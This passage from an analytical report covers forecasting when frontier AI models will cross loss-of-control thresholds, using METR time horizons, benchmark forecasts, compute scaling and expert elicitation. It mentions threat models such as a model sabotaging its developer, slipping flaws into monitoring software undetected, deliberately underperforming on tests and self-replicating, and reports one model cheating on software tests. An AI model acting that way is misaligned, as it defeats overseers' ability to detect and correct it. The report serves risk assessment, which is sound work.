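The 50% figure is a conditional forecast and the 41% figure is an unconditional one. Readers often cannot tell which kind a company has published. METR's template has an entry for "underlying assumptions", where a developer might write that its spending on computing power will keep growing. This could mean either that the percentiles hold only if spending grows, or that the developer expects growth and has already allowed for the chance that it is wrong. Under the Code, signatories are asked when they reasonably foresee having a model above the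 highest tier they have already reached, which most naturally means an unconditional forecast.

Conditional and unconditional forecasts are both useful, but an unconditional forecast can be circular. A responsible company might plan to pause training if its safeguards are not ready, which lowers the chance of an early crossing. If managers then delay the safeguards because the figure is low, they are relying on a pause that they would have to make because the safeguards weren't ready. To schedule safeguards, the developer should therefore ask how soon a model would cross if training continued without a pause.

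Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition fails. A developer could therefore avoid being scored on a bad forecast by calling a minor delay an interruption. The developer should define the condition as carefully as the threshold, for example as no pause of more than three months in training its most capable models.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Many people would object that nobody knows enough about future AI systems to justify a figure like 32%. People have long raised the same kind of objection to forecasts on other subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with the question of why the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Friedman and colleagues quote several sceptical authorities. John Stuart Mill thought that probabilities had no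 real value unless they came from large amounts of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes wrote of some questions that "We simply do not know". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction.

The objection has some force against the illustrative forecast. The 0.857 and the 13.6 months were calculated exactly from rough inputs, and a developer that published them unrounded would overstate how much it knew. But this is a reason to round the numbers, not to replace them with words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated about a 30% chance that a group of exiles could topple Fidel Castro. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the written report to President Kennedy described this only as "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable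 odds.

Friedman and colleagues also tested the objection on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts covered 380 questions about world politics. Rounding each forecast to the middle of one of three equal bands, similar to low, medium and high confidence, increased the forecasters' average error by 11.8%. Using two bands increased it by 31.4%. For the best 2% of forecasters, three bands more than tripled the average error, partly because their errors were small to begin with.

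These results are good evidence against replacing a probability with "low", "medium" or "high". They are much weaker evidence for exact percentages, because rounding to seven equal bands raised the average error across all forecasters by only 1.9%. About three-quarters of the original forecasts were already multiples of five percentage points. People also made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, whereas the illustrative developer's 90th percentile is four and a half years away. Friedman and colleagues warn that the data cannot show how precision affects forecasts several years ahead.

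A more radical version of the objection is that a one-off event has no probability at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it looks unique depends on the events one compares it with. The first crossing of a loss-of-control threshold has no exact precedent, but a forecaster could compare it with earlier cases in which models reached a difficult benchmark. This reply seems right, but different comparisons may give very different dates, and the data don't show which one to use.

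One response to this difficulty is to give a range. The economist Manski argues that analysts with partial knowledge should report intervals rather than feign certainty with single predictions. He suggests, for example, that the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost, should publish an interval for each one. A threshold forecast with three percentiles already follows much of this advice, since it doesn't claim to know the date. A range without probabilities, such as "one to four years", goes further by avoiding precise percentages. But it is hard to hold a company to such a range, because a crossing in month 50, just after the range ends, could be either a failure of the forecast or a mild surprise.

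Another response is to make the probabilities themselves imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. Defenders of imprecise probabilities think a rational person may hold such a range as a belief, without settling on a number inside it. The philosopher Mark Kaplan goes further, arguing that someone who insists on a single number fails to give the evidence its due.

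Formally, the forecaster replaces the single curve with a set of curves. Suppose the illustrative developer uses three. The first is the original lognormal curve, the second adds the 20% chance of never crossing, and the third assumes faster progress, with a median of 12 months and the same spread. These curves give probabilities of 32%, 25% and 50% for a crossing within 12 months, so the developer reports "between 25% and 50%".

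This is more candid than a single figure, but it has drawbacks. If the company would start building a safeguard at a 40% chance, it can't tell from the range whether to start. The endpoints are also exact numbers, so someone could ask why the range starts at 25% rather than 24%. And the range may not narrow as evidence comes in, because under the standard rule each member updates separately. After 12 months without a crossing, the three give 46%, 34% and 58% for the following 12 months, a range almost as wide as before. The member who expected fast progress had given a 50% chance of a crossing in those first 12 months, but the rule doesn't reduce that member's influence on the range when none occurs.

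The developer can fix much of this by publishing the three curves side by side and giving each a weight. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley, 2019) discusses using sets of probabilities with computer simulations, where a single distribution may represent severe uncertainty poorly. With equal weights, the three curves give an average chance of 36% within the first 12 months. After a year without a crossing, the weight on the fast curve falls from 33% to 26%, and the average for the following 12 months is 44%. Readers can see how much the models differ, and managers still have a number to act on. The weights are a matter of judgment, but critics can put in different ones and recalculate the average. Because the forecast rests on so little data, the developer should probably publish it this way and round every probability to the nearest 5%.

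## Extrapolating from measured capabilities

The illustrative developer needs evidence for its median of 18 months. Forecasters usually start by fitting a trend to past models' test scores and projecting it forward to the threshold. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

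Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the right type of file from a list of four, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours.

METR then timed skilled professionals as they attempted the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. For 21 tasks without usable human times, the researchers estimated the length.

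Next, AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt as a success or a failure. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers could fit an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

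A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above its horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.86, which makes its 80% horizon about a fifth as long, as is typical of the models Kwa and colleagues tested. It would complete about 89% of one-hour tasks and about 23% of 48-hour tasks.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new measurements, explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, as people often assume, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also an average over very uneven results. On tasks roughly as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had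 mixed results on the rest.

The human times come from people who had never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a few real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "12-hour task" might therefore take an employee who knows the code only an hour or two, and a developer that compares a model's time horizon with its own engineers' working days could badly overestimate the model.

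### From a trend to a date

METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the horizon's doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a November news report, gives a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days.

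If the doubling time stays constant, the projection needs only one line:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold horizon / current horizon)

A forecaster could start from the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Kwa and colleagues used 167 hours, a working month, as a threshold. They reasoned that a new employee often starts to be useful after about a month, and they could not rule out that a model with this horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm. The horizon would have to double about 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours to 167.

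| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 340 days | January 2027 |
| 122 days | Newsroom America, "every four months" | 460 days | May 2027 |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 500 days | June 2027 |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 750 days | Early 2028 |

The choice of doubling time moves the forecast date by more than a year. The longest series has the most data, but much of it comes from models built with methods that companies have since changed. The shortest reflects current methods but includes few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven models. A doubling time of about four months is a reasonable central figure, but forecasters should also give some weight to the other two.

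The illustrative developer has to start from its own best model because it is forecasting its own models' capabilities. If that model has a horizon of 6 hours rather than 12, the forecast date is one doubling time later. The developer should also allow for the delay between training and release. METR's trend uses release dates, but under the EU Code a company plausibly "has" a model as soon as training ends. Anthropic, for example, finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A projection based on release dates could therefore be several months late.

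### How far to trust the line

The current horizon is also uncertain. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 122 days, a model that starts at 5 hours needs about 620 days to reach 167 hours, and one that starts at 66 hours needs about 160. This spread is slightly wider than the one from the choice of doubling time. Some of the error does not affect the slope of the trend, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than the horizon of any single model, but a projection to a fixed threshold requires both.

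The slope also depends on the tasks. For models since 2023, METR's old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days, and the new set gave 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Although the models had not changed, the shorter doubling time moves the date more than four months earlier over 3.8 doublings.

The longest tasks matter most for a projection, and METR has the least data on them. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level by May 2026. Results in this range can also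 depend on how METR counts cheating, and METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. A threshold of 167 hours is about ten times the length at which METR's measurements become unreliable.

METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially on the enlarged set, but that models did worse when a task called for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. This suggests that the trend continues for work that a computer can check, but it is much weaker evidence about other work.

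The formula also treats all doublings as equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this by reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. It lets the data determine how difficulty varies with human time, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. In the reanalysis, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

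Their result should make forecasters wary of growth rates that rely heavily on models from the easy stretch. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so part of the growth since then came easily. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their curve is close to straight in the range of current models. Nobody yet knows whether it remains straight as far as 167 hours. The date will be earlier than projected if the curve flattens again and later if it steepens.

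The doubling time is also unlikely to stay constant. Kwa and colleagues expected AI systems that help with AI research to speed up the trend, and limits on the growth of computing power to slow it. There is now some evidence of a speed-up. According to The Indian Express, METR found in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That index doesn't measure time horizons, so a forecaster can't simply halve the doubling time.

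If the doubling time stays at 122 days, the horizon reaches 167 hours after 3.8 doublings, or about 460 days. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches that length in about 400 days, and if each takes 10% more, in about 530. These differences grow with the number of doublings, so a constant doubling time is a better approximation for the next year than for the next five.

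Statistical bands around a projection leave out much of this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to tasks of 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. To get a range of dates, the researchers refit the trend line to 10,000 random samples of the models. They caution that the range reflects variation between models, not uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, and they call the result an extrapolation that holds only if the trend continues.

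Kwa and colleagues similarly warned that their 80% interval for a 167-hour horizon, mid-2028 to mid-2030, did not include possible changes in the trend or doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, which accounted for most of their uncertainty. With a doubling time of 122 days, the projected date is now May 2027, a year before their interval begins.

### Apollo's forecasts of agent benchmarks

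Another approach is to forecast the score on a particular test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and the MATS training programme, did this for three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in open-source software, and Cybench tests cybersecurity skills. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research engineering, where a score of 1 represents the level of human experts.

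They forecast in two steps. In the first, they predicted a general measure of ability from a model's release date. This measure was the model's Elo rating, a score like those of chess players, which the Chatbot Arena website calculates from users' votes between pairs of answers. In the second, they predicted the benchmark score from the Elo rating:

Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Here c, d, e and f are numbers fitted to past models, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. For RE-Bench, where models can beat the experts, the ceiling is 1.67. The intermediate step is useful because almost all public frontier models have an Elo rating, whereas few have been tested on any one agent benchmark. The first line can therefore be fitted to more data than the second.

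The researchers compared six methods on 38 older models by fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. Predicting Elo ratings from the date, then scores from Elo, had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. Replacing Elo with a statistical summary of several benchmarks lowered the error to 8.2 points, but this method needed scores that were missing for many frontier models. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over years.

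The study is especially useful on capability elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple set of tools and 62.2% with the best public set-up. The researchers therefore made two forecasts, a low-elicitation one from their own set-up and a high-elicitation one that also used the best results on public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, they had only low-elicitation results.

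| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date of strong performance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

*Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts. The dates assume high elicitation for the first two benchmarks and low elicitation for RE-Bench.*

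The intervals come from 10,000 bootstrap samples. For each sample, the researchers drew a random set of models from their data, allowing repeats, and redid the forecast. All the distributions have a longer tail on the late side, like the illustrative developer's lognormal curve. The RE-Bench interval is almost eight years wide because it is based on scores from only eight models.

Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This is about six points below the central estimate of the high-elicitation forecast for January 2026, which is within the method's typical error. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, since their data mostly predated models that use extra computing power for reasoning. The low-elicitation forecast of 54% was for one simple set-up, so the 80.9% score does not refute it.

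Elicitation affected these forecasts more than most of the statistical choices did. With the simple set-up, the central date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028, almost two years later than with the best set-up. A company could make an error of this size without noticing if it forecasts from quick internal tests but defines its threshold by the most capable version of the model with the best tools.

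### Forecasts indexed to training compute

A company knows more about how much compute it will use to train its next model than about what the rest of the industry will do next year. It can therefore forecast how much training compute a model would need to cross the threshold, then convert that amount into a date.

Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example policy for companies whose models are still behind the frontier, a company sets thresholds as scores on inexpensive benchmarks. It then develops scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its training compute, and uses them to estimate how much compute a model would need to cross each threshold. It gives these estimates to an outside auditor every three to six months. Once the company has passed the first thresholds, it carries out a full evaluation of any model trained with at least four times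 the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. It also repeats the evaluation at least every six months, because models can improve after training.

Suppose the illustrative developer trains several small models, fits a curve to their scores and estimates that a model would cross the threshold with 20 times the effective compute of its current best. If its effective compute grows fourfold each year, this takes

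12 × ln(20) / ln(4) ≈ 26 months.

At tenfold growth it would take about 16 months. If the developer tested only each time compute quadrupled, it would test at 4, 16 and 64 times the current level. It could then pass the threshold soon after the second test and not find out until the third. The six-monthly evaluations reduce this risk.

The main advantage is that the forecast applies directly to a decision the company controls. A forecast that a model with 20 times the compute would probably cross a threshold remains useful if the training run is delayed by a year. METR's example policy uses the estimates in this way. Before training a larger model, the company must argue, partly from scaling laws, that the next increase in scale will not cross any threshold for which it lacks safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument.

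Training compute predicts capabilities less reliably when methods change. In the tests by Pimpale and colleagues, forecasts from training compute were about as accurate as forecasts from release dates when they predicted scores directly, but had twice the error when they used Elo as an intermediate step. Release dates probably did better because they also reflect improvements in algorithms. Compute can miss changes like the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR was confident did not come from faster growth in training compute. In principle, effective compute includes better algorithms, but a company can measure how much an algorithm helps only after it has been invented. A developer should therefore make both kinds of forecast and investigate if they differ by more than a few months.

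### From a score to a loss-of-control capability

All of these methods predict a score, but the developer still has to decide which score indicates a capability sufficient for loss of control. This is the hardest step, and METR does not claim to have taken it. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks related to AI research, it said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed the model's alignment.

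The tasks used to measure time horizons lack some of the difficulties of sabotage. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of scarce resources, and very few punish mistakes. A model that tried to sabotage its developer would face overseers looking for sabotage, and a single mistake could expose it. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model could carry out a sabotage campaign without being caught. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will pose serious risks. This goes too far, because a model that cannot complete a long technical project is unlikely to run a long campaign of sabotage.

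Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. He bases this on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. If he is right, models will take longer than the benchmark trend suggests to reach a threshold that requires messy work inside a company.

The error can also go the other way, because some dangerous abilities involve tasks that take a person little time. An engineer might need only ten minutes to write a subtle flaw into a program, and a model that deliberately does badly on a test doesn't need to complete a long task. A model with a short horizon could have these abilities. Surviving independently of its developer might require weeks of varied work, much of it unlike programming, so no single horizon would serve as the threshold for all of these abilities.

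People can disagree about whether a capability threshold has been crossed even when the available measure closely matches it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the point where AI speeds up its work enough to make two years of progress in one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached it. METR then estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR took this to show that the threshold "has already been crossed", in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But if only AI's share of the speed-up counts, the central estimate is about 1.8, just below the threshold, and the range is wide enough to support either answer. Judging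 from a software benchmark whether a model is "able to undermine human control" will be much harder than comparing a measured speed-up with a threshold stated as a speed-up.

One way to narrow the gap is to measure trends in the dangerous abilities themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out steps they would need to copy themselves and keep running without human help. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. That rise is fast, and the tests are more relevant to loss of control than a score for fixing software faults. But they use simplified, controlled settings. To survive on its own, a model would have to complete all the steps in sequence against real defences, so its chance of doing so could be far below 60%.

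The illustrative developer can adapt Apollo's two steps to the test it wrote for its own threshold, using the time horizon in place of the Elo rating. To reach the threshold, a model must insert a flaw into monitoring software without raising an alarm in at least 250 of 500 attempts. Suppose the developer's last three models, with horizons of 3, 6 and 12 hours, succeed 20, 30 and 50 times, which are success rates of 4%, 6% and 10%. The developer converts these rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and fits a straight line to them against the number of times the horizon has doubled.

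The line reaches 50% after about 4.5 more doublings, at a horizon of about 275 hours. At 122 days per doubling, this takes 18 months, the median of the developer's forecast. It would take 13 months at 89 days per doubling and 29 months at 196 days.

The link is far less certain than these dates suggest. If the oldest model had succeeded 30 times instead of 20, the fitted line would be much flatter, and the central date would move from 18 months to 33. The developer can reduce this sensitivity by testing more of its old models, which costs money but doesn't require waiting for new ones. It should also check which tasks the models succeeded on, because a model that succeeds only on the easiest few of the 50 tasks may improve at a very different rate once it can do those reliably.

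## Drawing on experts, panels and forecasting platforms

The illustrative developer cannot tell from a trend in test scores alone whether the trend will continue or how closely the tests track the ability to sabotage, but it can ask people who have thought about both questions. The EU Code allows this, and METR's template framework adds that surveys and aggregate forecasts may come from inside or outside the company.

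### How to get a distribution from a group

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from people. The developer starts by sending every expert the same question, with the full resolution criteria and the past test results, and each expert answers alone. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for this. To reduce overconfidence, each expert gives a best guess and a range, and chooses a confidence level for the range.

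The developer then has to convert the ranges to the same percentiles. Suppose an expert's best guess is that the crossing will come in 12 months, with 60% confidence that it will come in 6 to 24 months. On a lognormal curve, the expert's 80% range is about 4 to 34 months. If the developer entered 6 and 24 as the 10th and 90th percentiles, the expert would appear much more certain than they are.

Next, the experts see each other's estimates and reasons, and revise their own. In the Delphi method they do this anonymously over several rounds, which limits the pressure to conform, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In the IDEA protocol the experts hold a discussion but don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping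 AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Whoever runs the exercise then combines the revised estimates mathematically.

Drawing on experts and forecasters can take an afternoon or several months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament on existential and catastrophic risks. Hadshar describes how 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting tournaments) worked through four stages of deliberation in four months. The institute rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts, to encourage participants to explain their thinking.

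### Averaging probabilities or averaging percentiles

Suppose the illustrative developer asks two experts, Ana and Ben, when one of its models will cross the threshold. Ana's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 4.5, 9 and 18 months. Ben's are four times as long, at 18, 36 and 72 months. Both forecasts are lognormal.

The developer could average Ana's and Ben's percentiles. Their medians are 9 and 36 months, so the combined median would be 22.5 months. Or it could average their probabilities of a crossing by a given month. Ana gives 90% by month 18 and Ben gives 10%. The average is 50%, so the combined median would be 18 months.

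| | Ana | Ben | Averaged percentiles | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4.5 | 18 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| 50th percentile | 9 | 36 | 22.5 | 18 |
| 90th percentile | 18 | 72 | 45 | 56.8 |
| Chance within 12 months | 70% | 2% | 12% | 36% |

*Illustrative figures. Percentiles are in months.*

The two methods give medians only a few months apart but very different chances of early arrival. If the developer starts building a safeguard today that takes a year to finish, the chance that the capabilities will arrive first is 12% by one method and 36% by the other. A developer could report either figure as "the average of our experts" without saying which method it used.

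Averaging percentiles would be reasonable if Ana and Ben had the same view of AI progress and differed only because both were guessing. It is a poor choice if they disagree substantially, for example about whether the growth in time horizons will continue. In that case one of them is probably about right, but the combined forecast puts most of its weight on dates that Ana thinks are too late and Ben thinks are too early. Averaging probabilities keeps weight on both experts' dates, though the result tends to be too wide when the individual experts are well calibrated. Early crossings matter most for scheduling safeguards, so the developer should average probabilities for that purpose.

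Disagreement of this kind is common. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts. If the same were true of a threshold forecast, a developer that reported only a typical expert's range would understate the overall standard deviation by almost 30%. The institute's headline figures are usually the median expert's answers. A few extreme answers can't shift a median much, but a median doesn't show how far apart the experts are.

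### Asking experts what a test score means

Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* is an early precedent. METR lists its section on expert forecasts as reading for developers who have to estimate threshold dates. According to Murray and colleagues, forecasters predicted language models' capabilities and their effect on society, with the effect measured by the chance that AI would be among the public's top concerns in an opinion poll. Only the capability forecasts resemble a threshold forecast, because the public could become worried about AI over lost jobs or fake videos even if no model were close to evading its overseers.

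Murray and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, studied a narrower question. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy malware successfully inside a large company if it had already got in through targeted phishing emails and could use a language model of a given ability. The experts started from an earlier estimate by professional forecasters, who had put the chance at 25% without help from AI.

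To describe that ability, the researchers chose five of the 40 tasks in Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark that Apollo's researchers also used. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in their group, and two and a half minutes to revise the estimate.

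The experts thought the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they put it at 40–65%. The range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups that drew different conclusions from the same material. One group thought a model that could solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought it would help only a little, because real malware development is much messier than isolated puzzles.

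This is weak evidence about malware, since only seven people answered every question and the researchers discarded two people's answers because those two had misread the question. It is more useful as a warning about method, because members of each group had talked each other into a shared view, which made the seven estimates closer to two independent opinions. A developer should therefore keep the estimates people make before any discussion and run more than one group.

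The wording was also unclear. The experts asked how good the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had, and they assumed different things about whether the model could solve a task once or every time. Some also felt drawn to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The illustrative developer's sabotage rule already avoids most of this ambiguity by specifying the monitor, the permissions and the number of successes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also uses five levels of ability but spreads the two rounds over a longer period, which should ease the time pressure.

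The developer can estimate dates by combining the method of Murray and colleagues, who did not ask for dates, with a trend in time horizons. Suppose the developer's experts give the following chances that a model with a given time horizon could pass the sabotage test: 10% at 48 hours, 25% at 96, 45% at 192 and 65% at 384. The developer's best model has a horizon of 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches those four levels after 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, so the median is about 17 months. With METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days, the median would be about 27 months. This approach uses expert estimates instead of the fragile line through three test results, but the date still depends on the trend.

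### Current forecasts of neighbouring events

Several groups publish dates for events that sound similar to a loss-of-control threshold.

| Event | Median date | Main difference from a loss-of-control threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success (Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026) | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2037 (public) | Covers software skill, at whichever company gets there first |
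| Artificial general intelligence (same survey) | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts), if it comes before 2100 | Requires much broader abilities |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project, April 2026) | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 (two authors) | Depends on what the leading company would prefer |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | 2027 | Covers research ability, and assumes no deliberate slowdown |

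The eight-hour question is the closest to something the developer can measure. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. METR's AI R&D tier also involves eight-hour tasks, but it requires 50% reliability on machine-learning projects. A model's 80% time horizon is typically about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so a model that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours.

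The developer can use this to convert the panel's date into a date for crossing the threshold. In its own test results, the line reached the threshold at a 50% horizon of about 275 hours. That is 2.8 doublings beyond 40 hours, or about 11 months at 122 days per doubling. If frontier models reach 40 hours in 2028, as the superforecasters predict, they would reach 275 hours between late 2028 and late 2029. The experts' date of 2030 would imply an even later crossing. The developer's own median, counted from November 2026, is May 2028.

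The panel's dates look late, though. During the survey, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. If 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, those doublings would take about five and a half months at the four-month doubling time and nine months at the slowest of METR's rates, so the date would be early 2027 at the latest. A panelist who gives 2030 either expects a sharp slowdown or may not have thought about the trend in this way. The developer should find out which before giving the panel's date much weight.

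The date for artificial general intelligence is much less relevant. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A model could learn to hide flaws from a monitor long before it could outperform a good lawyer, and would be dangerous even if it were expensive to run.

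The 2050 median assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, half of 80%, and the overall median is closer to 2057. Panelists were also predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so each of them was forecasting other people's opinions. This kind of question is easy to misreport. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising an earlier report after an error over such a question.

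The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, forecasts milestones that are closer to the AI R&D thresholds. It defines the "automated coder" milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included new METR data and shorter estimates of the doubling time.

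In August the group added two methods that do not use time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Each author then weighted the three methods, and the AI Futures Project combined them as a mixture, which means averaging probabilities. The authors also adjusted the results by hand. For example, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown factors.

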